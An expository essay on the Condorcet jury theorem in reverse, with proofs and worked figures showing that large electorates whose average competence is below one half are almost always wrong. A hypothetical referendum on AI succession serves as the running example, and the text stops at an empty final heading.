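# When the Condorcet jury theorem reverses: large electorates whose average competence is below one half

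## The jury theorem and the assumptions it makes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political reformer, published his jury theorem about majority voting in 1785. Suppose that a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member is a little more likely to vote for the correct option than for the wrong one. If the members also err independently, a majority of them is right more often than any single member, and a majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. Political philosophers use the theorem to argue that democracies make good decisions.

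By the same mathematics, if each member is a little more likely to vote for the wrong option than the right one, a majority of a very large group is almost certain to be wrong. This reverse result matters most for decisions that a whole population would make once and could not undo. AI succession, the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the beings who inhabit and direct the future, would be such a decision. Whether a huge majority could be almost certainly wrong in a vote on it depends on whether the theorem's assumptions would hold and whether the voters would be more likely right than wrong.

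### The theorem in both directions

The choice has exactly two options. A jury that must convict or acquit faces such a choice, and so does an electorate in a yes-or-no referendum. The option with more than half of the votes wins. (An odd number of voters rules out ties, so mathematicians usually assume one.)

A voter's *competence* is the probability that they vote for the correct option on a given question. The theorem's conclusion depends on whether competence is above or below one half, the competence of a fair coin. Competence does not measure intelligence or goodwill. A clever and conscientious juror who has just heard a convincing liar may be well below one half in that trial and well above it in the next. The theorem also does not require voters to want the correct outcome. Selfish and careless voters have a competence too, and motives matter only so far as they change it.

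*Independence* means that one voter's being right gives no information about whether another is right. Formally, the probability that any given set of voters are all right equals the product of their competences. A secret ballot keeps voters from copying each other's votes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it does not guarantee independence, because votes can share causes without influencing each other. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language and sit in the same overheated room. If one juror reaches the right verdict, the witnesses are more likely to have been honest, so the other jurors are more likely to be right as well.

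Condorcet's version adds some simplifications. Every voter has the same competence, *p*, and *p* stays the same however many voters join. It also makes no difference which option happens to be the correct one, although a real juror might be better at recognising guilt than innocence; unequal error rates of this kind are one of the modifications in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*. With these assumptions, the probability that a majority of *n* voters is right is

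$$P_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* of the *n* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. The theorem describes what happens to this quantity as *n* grows:

- If *p* is above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises with every pair of voters added, and it tends to 1.
- If *p* is below one half, the probability falls with every pair of voters added, and it tends to 0.
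- If *p* is exactly one half, the probability stays at one half for every odd *n*.

Textbooks often state the theorem only for competence above one half. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, also covers competence below one half and includes the corollary that the best jury then has one member.

Three voters are enough to see both effects. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. With a competence of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, since any of the three may be the one who errs, and each way has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which makes 0.432 together. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The same sum for other competences gives:

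| | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.216 |
| Exactly two right | 0.288 | 0.375 | 0.432 |
| Majority right | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.648 |

So two extra voters lift a 0.6 to 0.648 and drag a 0.4 down to 0.352. The two shifts are equal in size because a voter who is right with probability 0.4 is wrong with probability 0.6: a group of such voters finds the wrong option exactly as well as the better group finds the right one. (The full proof, and how fast the probability collapses in an electorate of millions, come in the next section.)

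The results in this example depend on the voters being independent. If the second and third voters copy the first, the majority is right exactly as often as the first voter, with probability 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other. Copying therefore removes both the better group's gain from majority voting and the worse group's loss.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a study of voting in organisations whose members govern them online, notes that a large enough crowd of independent voters, each barely better than a coin toss, outperforms any finite group of decision-makers unless someone in that group is infallible. Conversely, a large enough crowd of independent voters who are each barely worse than a coin toss does worse than any single person with a fixed chance of being right, however small, and so does worse than a randomly chosen member of the crowd.

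Conclusions this strong are a reason to doubt the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the infallible crowd as an untenable idea, and jury theorems that lead to it as possible arguments against their own assumptions. The same doubt applies to the reverse result, so the conclusion that a large electorate is almost certainly wrong is only as credible as the assumptions that its voters are independent and that their average competence is below one half.

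### What "correct" has to mean

The jury theorem and its reverse assume that one option is correct, and that what makes it correct does not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the count comes out. Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, calls the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these results. It fits a view of democracy in which voting aims to track the truth rather than to represent people's preferences fairly. Haret (2024), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, points out that on the truth-tracking view every voter can be wrong. If "correct" just means "whatever the people want", they cannot all be wrong, and the reverse result does not apply.

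The facts that determine which vote is correct can be of several kinds. When logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, a logical fact settles who is right. When climate scientists vote on a forecast for 2100, the temperature in 2100 will settle it. When a parliament votes on whether to give the health system more money, the answer also depends on normative facts, which are facts about what is good or what people ought to do. A vote on AI succession would depend on what the successors would be like, which is a fact about the future, and on whether a future with them and without people would be better, which is a normative fact.

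The theorem can apply to moral questions even if moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks about them, is false. Constructivists hold that people make moral facts, for instance through the standards that a society comes to share, and such facts are enough for the theorem if the society made them before the vote. A population that has long condemned cruelty can hold a referendum on some practice and get the answer wrong by its own standard, say because most voters do not know what the practice involves. The theorem does not apply when the vote itself creates the standard.

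Some critics hold that political and moral questions, or many of them, have no true answers. The political theorist Russell Muirhead raised this objection in 2014 against Hélène Landemore, who had defended democracy on the ground that many people decide better than a few. The objection is plainly right about some votes. A town choosing between two fountain designs, for example, may be expressing only what its people like. But Hawthorne argues in *Probabilistic Logic of Majority Judgments* that at least some ballots serve to identify which proposal would best promote the public good, and on those ballots a voter can be mistaken.

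If the critics are right that a question has no correct answer, neither the reverse result nor the favourable result applies to it, and nobody can cite the size of a majority as evidence that the majority chose well. Anyone who argues that eight billion people could hardly all be mistaken about AI succession is therefore assuming that the question has a correct answer.

Suppose there are no moral facts, and voters simply want a future full of beings who enjoy their lives. Whether the AI systems on offer would enjoy anything is still a factual question, so a majority that votes "yes" because of a false belief about it has made a mistake by its own standards. I think the critics' scepticism about moral truth therefore rules out some possible mistakes but not all of them.

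A more practical difficulty is that the question on a ballot can be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The correct candidate can differ between these readings. "Should AI replace humanity?" is more ambiguous still, since the answer may depend on whether one asks what is good for the people now alive or for everyone who would ever exist. Voters' competence has no definite value until someone specifies which question they are answering.

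### What Condorcet wrote in 1785

The theorem comes from Condorcet's *Essai*, a long book that applied mathematical analysis to the probability that majority decisions are right. He wanted to know under what conditions there is an adequate guarantee that the majority decision of an assembly or a tribunal is true. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who later worked on the same problem, credited him with the first attempt to calculate the probability of such decisions and praised the idea of treating the defendant's guilt or innocence as the unknown cause of the verdict (*Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements*, 2019 English translation). Condorcet held that a just society should have an assurance of 144,767 in 144,768, or about 0.999993, before it convicts someone (Daston 2007, *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*).

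*Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie* (Peyre 2017) quotes a passage in which Condorcet explains that people first submitted to the majority for the sake of peace, rather than to find the truth, because it made sense to place authority where the force was. He thought his own age could ask more of majority rule. He argued that those who control public force have an interest in using it only to back decisions that conform to the truth, and therefore in giving representatives rules that guarantee the quality of their decisions.

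Condorcet wrote that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened men, and that its members will probably combine great ignorance with many prejudices on a good number of subjects, some of which may be very important. He concluded that it can be dangerous to give a democratic constitution to an unenlightened people, and that a pure democracy would suit only a people much more enlightened and much less prejudiced than any in recorded history.

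Daston explains that Condorcet used "prejudices" to mean false beliefs that authority instils and that people then hold stubbornly. Ignorance alone might leave a voter guessing, with a competence of one half. A false belief that many voters have learned from the same authority can push their competence below one half and make them err in the same direction.

Peyre's quotation gives no figure for how often such voters are right, so it leaves open whether Condorcet tied the warning to a probability of one half. Peyre is also a secondary source, as are the others that bear on the point. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, calls the *Essai* one of the most cited and least read works in voting theory. It runs to 495 pages, of which 191 are a preliminary discourse for readers who would not follow the algebra, and when Urken wrote there was no full English edition. The historian Keith Baker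 had translated the preliminary discourse for students, but he cut some passages, including the opening of Condorcet's summary on "numerous" assemblies.

The theorem holds *p* fixed, so adding voters only moves the probability of a correct majority towards one or zero, depending on whether *p* is above or below one half. Condorcet warned that size also changes *p*, because a larger assembly has to take in less enlightened members. An assembly that starts above one half could therefore fall below it by growing. This makes it misleading to describe him simply as a supporter of large electorates, as *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) does when it remarks that he used his model to argue for wider participation. The model supports wider participation only as long as the people who join keep average competence above one half.

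In the *Essai*, Condorcet recommended a smaller, more select body for decisions that a large assembly would probably get wrong, and decision rules suited to the people deciding. He also considered requiring larger majorities for grave decisions, a rule discussed later. Urken reports that Condorcet insists throughout the book that the voters' enlightenment matters more than any other feature of a voting process. Condorcet thought it rational for individuals to accept the state's authority only if the community's judgement was more likely to be correct than their own. He did not suppose that his simplifications described real assemblies, and one part of the *Essai* considers voters whose competence differs from one decision to the next, voters who influence one another, and voters who act in bad faith.

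Condorcet had been wary of the people, but according to the *Editors' Introduction* to an English translation of his last work, a sketch of the progress of the human mind, he became a resolute democrat during the French Revolution. He drafted most of a constitution for a representative democracy and a plan for state education, and he looked to public education to enlighten the mass of the people. Daston writes that Condorcet believed adults can rarely get rid of prejudices they absorbed when young, which helps to explain his emphasis on schools.

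## Why a large electorate below one half is almost always wrong

Pierre-Simon Laplace stated the reverse result in words in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If each member of an assembly is more likely to err than not, he wrote, the majority will probably be wrong, and this becomes more likely as the assembly grows. He expected members to err where they know little about a subject, where the subject needs delicate reasoning, or where the truth contradicts established prejudice. He concluded that assemblies should vote on matters that most people can judge.

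The proof needs only Condorcet's assumptions, among them that every voter has the same competence *p*. The next two sections cover voters of unequal competence and correlated votes. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, also list the assumption that both options are equally likely to be correct before the vote, but the proof does not use it. Prior odds matter when inferring from the result which option is correct, but they do not affect how often voters of competence *p* produce a correct majority.

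### Swapping the labels

Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, and an observer has mixed up which option is correct. Each voter picks the wrong option with probability 1 − *p*, so the observer, who takes that option for the correct one, credits the voters with a competence of 1 − *p*. From the observer's point of view, the chance of a correct majority is *P*ₙ(1 − *p*). But every majority that the observer scores as correct is really wrong, and with an odd number of voters exactly one of the options gets a majority. The two chances therefore add up to 1:

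$$P_n(p)+P_n(1-p)=1$$

Any result for competence above one half now gives a result for competence below it. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that 1,001 voters with a competence of 0.51 choose correctly with probability 0.737, so 1,001 voters with a competence of 0.49 do so with probability 0.263. They also calculated a probability of 0.979 for 101 voters with a competence of 0.6, so the probability for 101 voters at 0.4 is 0.021. As the electorate grows, the probability of a correct choice tends to 1 at a competence of 0.51, so it tends to 0 at 0.49. List and Goodin remark that the theorem "works equally dramatically in reverse". Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves the case above one half in full and leaves the case below it as an exercise.

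With an even number of voters, the two chances add up to 1 minus the probability of a tie. The argument also requires a voting rule that treats both options alike. If one option needs two thirds of the votes and the other needs only one third, swapping the labels changes the rule, and the equation no longer holds.

### What two more voters do

The symmetry proves the reverse result but does not explain why extra voters do harm. For that, start with 2*k* + 1 voters and add two, so that the total stays odd. A correct majority needs *k* + 1 correct votes before the new voters arrive and *k* + 2 afterwards. Two votes can overturn a lead of one vote and nothing larger, so the new voters change the outcome in only two cases:

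- Exactly *k* of the original voters are right, so the wrong option leads by one vote, and both new voters are right. The majority goes from wrong to right.
- Exactly *k* + 1 of the original voters are right, so the correct option leads by one vote, and both new voters are wrong. The majority goes from right to wrong.

There are $\binom{2k+1}{k}$ ways to choose which *k* voters are right, and equally many ways to choose which *k* + 1 are. The probability of a rescue is therefore

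$$\binom{2k+1}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{k+1}\cdot p^{2}=\binom{2k+1}{k}\,[p(1-p)]^{k+1}\,p$$

and the probability of a spoiled majority is

$$\binom{2k+1}{k}p^{k+1}(1-p)^{k}\cdot(1-p)^{2}=\binom{2k+1}{k}\,[p(1-p)]^{k+1}\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the effect of the extra pair:

$$P_{2k+3}(p)-P_{2k+1}(p)=\binom{2k+1}{k}\,[p(1-p)]^{k+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Everything on the right except 2*p* − 1 is positive (as long as *p* is neither 0 nor 1), so the pair hurts whenever 2*p* − 1 is negative, that is, whenever *p* is below one half. Grossi derives the same formula in different notation. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) applies the argument to classifiers, computer programs that sort items into two classes and that engineers often combine by majority vote.

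When competence is below one half, adding two voters makes a correct majority less likely, because the new voters are both wrong much more often than they are both right. This outweighs the fact that close votes are wrong by one vote more often than they are right by one vote, which gives the new voters more wrong majorities to correct than right ones to overturn. With a competence of 0.4, a single voter is wrong with probability 0.6 and two new voters are both right with probability 0.16, so they correct a wrong result with probability 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The single voter is right with probability 0.4 and the two new voters are both wrong with probability 0.36, so they overturn a right result with probability 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. The difference of 0.048 is the fall from 0.4 to 0.352 in the three-voter example of the previous section.

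The next pair lowers the chance from 0.352 to about 0.317, and the pair after that to about 0.290. Every added pair lowers the chance, but by less than the one before, because larger groups are less often within one vote of a tie. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, this steady change as the group grows was the new part of Condorcet's theorem, since the limit follows from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew.

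### How fast the chance falls

The law of large numbers implies that the probability of a correct majority falls towards zero as the electorate grows, rather than levelling off above it. The law applies to repeated independent trials. In the simplest case, as a coin is tossed more times, the share of heads settles near the coin's probability of heads. List and Goodin point out that the gap between the number of heads and an even split usually grows with more tosses, while the gap as a proportion of tosses shrinks. A fair coin might give 60 heads in 100 tosses and 530 in 1,000, so the excess over half rises from 10 heads to 30 but falls from 10% of the tosses to 3%.

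A voter with a competence of 0.49 is like a coin that shows the correct option 49 per cent of the time. In an electorate of 100, the expected number of correct votes is one short of half, but chance typically moves the count by about five votes either way, so the correct option often wins anyway. With 10,000 voters, the expected shortfall is 100 votes and the typical movement is only about 50. With a million, the shortfall is 10,000 and the movement about 500. The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of voters, but the movement grows only in proportion to the square root of that number, so in a large enough electorate the correct option almost never wins.

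A short counting argument gives a limit on how much chance remains. Write *d* for the distance 1/2 − *p*, and think of each possible vote as a list that records which voters are right. A list with *h* right voters has probability $p^h(1-p)^{n-h}$. If the majority is right, then *h* is more than half of *n*, and because *p* is smaller than 1 − *p*, that probability is at most $[p(1-p)]^{n/2}$. When *n* is odd, exactly half of the 2ⁿ possible lists have a correct majority. Multiplying the number of lists by the largest probability that any of them can have gives

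$$P_n(p)\;\le\;2^{\,n-1}[p(1-p)]^{n/2}\;=\;\tfrac12\,(1-4d^2)^{n/2}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,e^{-2nd^2}$$

The equality holds because *p*(1 − *p*) equals 1/4 − *d*², and the last step uses the fact that 1 − *x* is never more than $e^{-x}$. Statisticians usually quote the bound without the factor of one half, as a case of Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P_n(p)\;\le\;e^{-2n(1/2-p)^2}$$

For voters with a competence of 0.49, the exact chances and the bound are:

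| Voters | Expected lead of the wrong option | Chance that the majority is right | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 votes | 0.420 | 0.980 |
| 1,001 | 20 votes | 0.263 | 0.819 |
| 10,001 | 200 votes | 0.0227 | 0.135 |
| 100,001 | 2,000 votes | 1.26 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |

The bound is nearly useless for 101 voters and about sixteen times too high even for 100,001. But it falls exponentially in *n*, which proves that the chance of a correct majority goes to zero at least that fast. In the last row, the majority is right in about one of every eight billion elections, although each voter is only one percentage point worse than a coin flip.

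The bound depends on the number of voters and the distance from one half only through the product *nd*². Halving the distance therefore quadruples the electorate needed for the same bound. The bound is about two in a billion for 1,000 voters with an average competence of 0.4, 100,000 at 0.49 and 10 million at 0.499.

### The narrow zone around one half

National electorates are so large that the result is in doubt only if average competence is very close to one half. With 100 million voters, plus one to prevent a tie, chance typically moves the share of correct votes by 0.005 percentage points. The majority is right with probability 0.16 if competence is 49.995 per cent, and 0.84 if it is 50.005 per cent. The outcome is seriously uncertain between these values, a range of one hundredth of a percentage point. The majority's chance of being right falls to 0.023 at 49.99 per cent and about 3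 in 100,000 at 49.98 per cent. At 49.9 per cent, the bound puts it below 10⁻⁸⁶.

The zone's width is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of voters, or about a thousandth of a percentage point for eight billion people.

Owen and colleagues call a competence of exactly one half the "knife-edge" case. They note that for a large group, knowing whether competence is above or below one half is nearly enough to estimate how well the group will decide. A fall in competence from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent would be too small to notice in any single voter, yet it takes a national electorate from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong.

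No actual electorate has a 10⁻⁸⁶ chance of being right, because even a small probability that the votes are not independent is vastly larger than that number. But the direction of the result still holds under modest doubt about independence, so size does not protect a group of voters who lean towards the wrong option.

In a large electorate, the wrong option can be almost certain to win even if its margin is small. At a competence of 0.49, it gets about 51 per cent of the vote, whether there are a hundred thousand voters or a hundred million. For independent voters to give it 80 per cent, their competence would have to be about 0.2. So in a vote on AI succession, the wrong option could win narrowly if voters were only slightly misled, but they would have to be badly misled for it to win by a landslide.

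### One voter against the whole electorate

If officials drew one ballot at random and followed it, the decision would be correct with probability *p*. When *p* is above zero and below one half, each added pair of voters lowers the majority's chance of being correct, so the single ballot does better than a majority vote of three or more. With 100,001 voters at *p* = 0.49, the single ballot is right 49 per cent of the time, while the majority is almost never right.

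The gap between majority vote and a random ballot is widest when average competence is just below one half. In a huge electorate, the majority is almost always wrong, while a random ballot is right with a probability equal to average competence. Using majority vote instead of a random ballot therefore lowers the chance of a correct decision by about 0.1 when average competence is 0.1, and by almost one half when it is 0.49.

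This is a weak argument for the random ballot. Any voter with competence 0.1 is wrong nine times in ten, and a coin toss would do better than any voter below one half. Reversing the majority's choice would do better still, but nobody has a reason to do that without knowing that competence is below one half.

By symmetry, the random ballot loses exactly as much accuracy relative to majority rule at 0.51 as it gains at 0.49. Someone who thinks these two values equally likely has no reason to prefer either method, because each would be right half the time.

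A very large electorate is right if competence is above one half and wrong if it is below, so the chance that the majority is right is the probability that competence is above one half. The chance that a random ballot is right is the expected competence. Suppose competence is either 0.6 or 0.4. If an official is 80 per cent confident that it is 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.8 and a random ballot with probability 0.56, so the official should hold the ordinary vote. If the official is only 40 per cent confident, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.48. Drawing a ballot therefore raises the chance of being right by 0.08 in the second case but lowers it by 0.24 in the first.

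### More than two options

When a ballot has more than two options, one half is no longer the threshold. List and Goodin study plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. They assume that one option is correct and that voters choose independently, each with the same probability of picking a given option. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, then the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

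With more than two options, a large electorate voting by plurality can be reliable even when competence is far below one half. List and Goodin calculate that 101 voters choose correctly with probability 0.974 when each votes for the correct option with probability 0.35 and for the four others with probabilities 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The wrong votes are split among four options, so none of them is likely to beat the correct one.

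The mirror result follows because List and Goodin's proof does not require the most likely option to be correct. If each voter's most likely choice is the same wrong option, its chance of winning tends to 1 as the electorate grows, and the correct option's chance tends to 0. For three options that each voter chooses with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, they find that the leading option wins among 1,001 voters with probability 0.965. If the correct option is the one at 0.35, each voter does better than random guessing, which would be right one time in three, but the correct option still loses at least 96 times in 100.

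When average competence is above one half, the correct option is more popular than any wrong one, so a large electorate is almost certainly right. When it is below 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options, some wrong option must be more popular than the correct one, so a large electorate is almost certainly wrong. Between 1/*k* and one half, the result also depends on whether voters' errors are spread across the wrong options or concentrated on one.

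Other voting rules do not remove the problem. List and Goodin compared plurality with four rules that use each voter's full ranking of the options, including the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. With 51 voters and probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the leading option won outright with probability 0.666 under plurality and between 0.737 and 0.775 under the other four. All five rules treat the options alike, so a wrong leading option would win with the same probabilities, and the other four rules would elect it more often than plurality would.

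Adding an option can also make a bad result more likely. Suppose that a ballot on AI succession offers "accept" and "refuse", that refusing is correct, and that each voter accepts with probability 0.51. In a group of 51 voters, "accept" wins with probability 0.557. If the ballot also offers "postpone", and each voter now chooses "refuse" with probability 0.25 and "postpone" with probability 0.24, then "accept" wins with probability 0.972, according to List and Goodin's figures. Each voter is as likely to accept as before, but the votes against accepting are now split between two options.

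## When voters differ: what the average decides

Real voters differ in competence. In a referendum on a new tax, an accountant might be right with probability 0.8, and a neighbour who believes a false rumour about the tax with probability 0.3. Condorcet's conclusion still holds despite such differences, as long as the votes are independent. Owen and colleagues proved that if average competence stays at a fixed value above one half as the electorate grows, the chance of a correct majority tends to 1. If it stays at a fixed value below one half, the chance tends to 0. According to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), the same results hold when the average changes as voters join, provided that it stays clear of one half in the limit.

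Most voters can have a competence above one half while the average is below it. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters have a competence of 0.55 and the other 40 per cent have a competence of 0.4. The minority is far enough below one half to bring the average down to 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.49, so a large electorate of this kind is almost always wrong.

The proof for unequal voters follows the same idea as before: the expected shortfall of correct votes outgrows the movement that chance can cause. The expected number of correct votes is the sum of the competences. If the average lies a distance *d* below one half, that sum is *nd* votes short of half. The variance of the count, which measures how widely chance spreads it, is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all voters, and this is at most *n*/4. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result, says that a random quantity strays from its expected value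 by a given distance with a probability of at most the variance divided by the distance squared. Therefore

$$P_n\;\le\;\frac{n/4}{(nd)^2}=\frac{1}{4nd^2}$$

For 100 million voters with an average competence of 0.49, this gives a chance of at most one in 40,000 that the majority is right. The true chance is far smaller, since the Hoeffding bound from the previous section also holds for voters of unequal competence, with the average in place of *p*.

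Owen and colleagues worked out which mix of voters, for a given average competence, makes a correct majority most likely and which makes it least likely. They doubted that Chebyshev's inequality would yield an easy proof, but Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, later used it to prove a stronger theorem in a few lines. The longer method of Owen and colleagues also shows how the majority in a small group can be probably right even when average competence is below one half, or probably wrong when the average is above it.

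### Small groups that break the pattern

Three voters with competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 have an average competence of 0.48. The third voter is always wrong, so the majority is right only if the other two are both right, which happens with probability 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.5184. The majority is therefore right more often than not, although average competence is below one half.

A group can also have an average competence above one half and a majority that is more likely to be wrong than right. Competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52. The majority is wrong whenever both weaker voters are, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.5184 = 0.4816. In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman (1984) mention a group of eleven with an average of 0.51 and a majority that is right with probability 0.48.

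These cases arise because a majority of three needs only two correct votes, so a third adds nothing. In the first group, two voters have all the competence, and their votes are enough for a majority. In the second, one voter is certain to be right, which accounts for 1 of the total competence of 1.56. The other two share the remaining 0.56, and at least one of them must also vote correctly. When three voters average 0.48, the majority's chance of being right is 0.470 if they are equally competent. It can be as high as 0.518, as in the first group, or as low as 0.392, with competences of 1, 0.22 and 0.22.

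Owen and colleagues found that when average competence is very close to one half, the best mix for the correct option gives a bare minority of voters a competence of 0 and the remaining voters equal competence. The worst mix gives a bare minority a competence of 1, with the rest again equal. In a group of three, a reversal is possible only if the average lies between about 0.471 and 0.529, and the range narrows as the group grows. Their formula implies that a majority of 101 voters with an average below one half can be right more often than not only if that average exceeds 0.498. For a reversal in a group of any size, the expected number of correct votes has to be within about a fifth of one vote of half the number of voters. An electorate of millions is extremely unlikely to meet that condition.

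Further from one half, differences between voters make the majority follow the average more closely. The variance of the number of correct votes is

$$\sum p_i(1-p_i)=n\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sum (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the average. The last sum is zero if everyone is equal and grows as voters differ more, so differences leave less room for chance. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a general version of this in 1956: for a given average, the count is most spread out when all the probabilities are equal (*Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009)). With 10,001 voters who all have a competence of 0.49, the majority is right with probability 0.0227. If half of them have a competence of 0.89 and half 0.09, the average is the same, but the probability falls to about 0.0004.

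Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that groups with unequal competences do better than equal groups with the same average when that average is at least 1/2 + 1/(2*n*). Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result for every average above one half, but this is too strong. Three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, yet their majority is right less often than that of three voters who are all at 0.52, which is right with probability 0.530. Swapping the correct and wrong options shows that if the average is at most 1/2 − 1/(2*n*), the correct option has its best chance when all voters are equally competent. In a large electorate whose average is below one half, differences among voters therefore make the wrong result more likely.

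A reversal also requires some voters with competence above one half and some below. Feld and Grofman proved that if every voter has a competence of at least one half, spreading out the competences without changing their average cannot make the majority less accurate. By symmetry, if no voter is above one half, spreading out the competences in this way cannot make the majority more accurate, and the majority does no better than the average voter.

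Small groups can also lose accuracy by growing, even if every new member is more likely to be right than wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews results on this trade-off between the number of voters and their average competence. If two voters with a competence of 0.55 join one with a competence of 0.9, their majority is right with probability 0.748. If more voters at 0.55 join, the group needs about 150 members before its majority is as reliable as the first voter alone. If the newcomers' competence is below one half, the majority never becomes that reliable, however many join.

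### An average of exactly one half

If every voter has a competence of one half, the majority is right half the time. Owen and colleagues found that if voters differ and only their average competence is one half, the majority's chance of being right can be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61, and this range does not close as the group grows.

The lower limit comes from the worst mix. Suppose that (*n* − 1)/2 voters are always right. The competences must add up to *n*/2, so the other (*n* + 1)/2 voters have a total of only one half to share, which gives each of them a competence of 1/(*n* + 1). One more correct vote would make a majority, so the group errs only if all of these voters are wrong. Its chance of being right is

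$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{(n+1)/2}\;\longrightarrow\;1-e^{-1/2}\approx 0.39$$

For three voters the formula gives 0.4375, and for five voters 0.4213. Swapping right and wrong gives the upper limit of $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61. A bare minority is then always wrong, and the majority is right only if every other voter is right.

These extremes occur only when nearly every voter is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. If a reasonable share of voters are unsure, the number of correct votes varies by many votes around half the total, and the majority's chance of being right is again close to one half. An average of exactly one half matters little in practice, because no one could arrange for millions of competences to average exactly that.

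### How far from one half the average must be

The theorem of Owen and colleagues assumes that average competence settles at a value other than one half. It does not cover the case where the average approaches one half as voters join, which could happen if each new group of voters knows less than the last. Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, showed that a majority need not approach certainty even if every voter is better than a coin. Suppose that the first voter is always right, the second has a competence of 0.75, and the *i*-th has a competence of 1/2 + 1/(2*i*). Among a million such voters, the expected number of correct votes is only about seven more than half, while chance typically moves the count by about 500. The majority is right with probability 0.506, much less often than the first voter alone. If the *i*-th voter's competence is instead 1/2 − 1/(2*i*), every voter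 is worse than a coin, yet the majority of a million is still right with probability 0.494.

Berend and Paroush found the exact condition. Writing $\bar p_n$ for the average competence of the first *n* voters, the chance of a correct majority tends to 1 if and only if

$$\left(\bar p_n-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt n\;\to\;\infty$$

By symmetry, the chance of a correct majority tends to 0 if and only if $(\tfrac12-\bar p_n)\sqrt n$ grows without limit, meaning that the expected shortfall in correct votes becomes arbitrarily large compared with the random variation in the count. Average competence can approach one half and still satisfy this condition, as long as it does so slowly enough. For example, if the $i$-th voter's competence is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2i^{1/4}}$, the hundred-millionth voter's competence is 0.495, and the first 100 million voters average 0.4933. Their expected shortfall is about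 667,000 votes, compared with a typical random variation of at most 5,000.

The condition needs what Berend and Paroush call a "reasonably balanced" electorate, in which some fixed share of voters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. Without that, a majority can be reliable even when average competence is barely above one half. In their example, every voter after the first is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and the right ones always slightly outnumber the wrong ones. Chance cannot overturn their lead, so the majority is right every time, although average competence tends to one half. Berend and Paroush think such an electorate is hard to imagine in practice.

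A country's electorate has a fixed size, so for a real vote the value of $(\bar p-\tfrac12)\sqrt n$ is more useful than its limit. In the previous section's example of 100 million voters, averages of 49.99 and 49.98 per cent give values of −1 and −2. If all voters are equally competent, a value of −2 means the majority in any large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

*On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) examines how likely a large electorate is to meet the condition when nobody has any evidence about its voters. It models each voter's competence as a separate random draw from a distribution with a mean of one half, such as one in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The total surplus then typically grows only in proportion to √*n*, no faster than the chance variation in the vote, so the majority's probability of being right almost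 surely does not approach 1. If the mean of the distribution is above one half, the majority almost surely becomes reliable, and if it is below one half, the majority almost surely becomes reliably wrong.

The model treats uncertainty about each voter's competence as independent, but someone who does not know whether a question is misleading is unsure about all the voters at once. Romaniega Sancho notes that if all voters have the same unknown competence, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the favourable theorem holds with probability one half. This shared-competence model seems closer to the position of someone facing an unfamiliar question such as AI succession, although the probability of one half comes from the assumed distribution and not from evidence.

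### The miracle of aggregation

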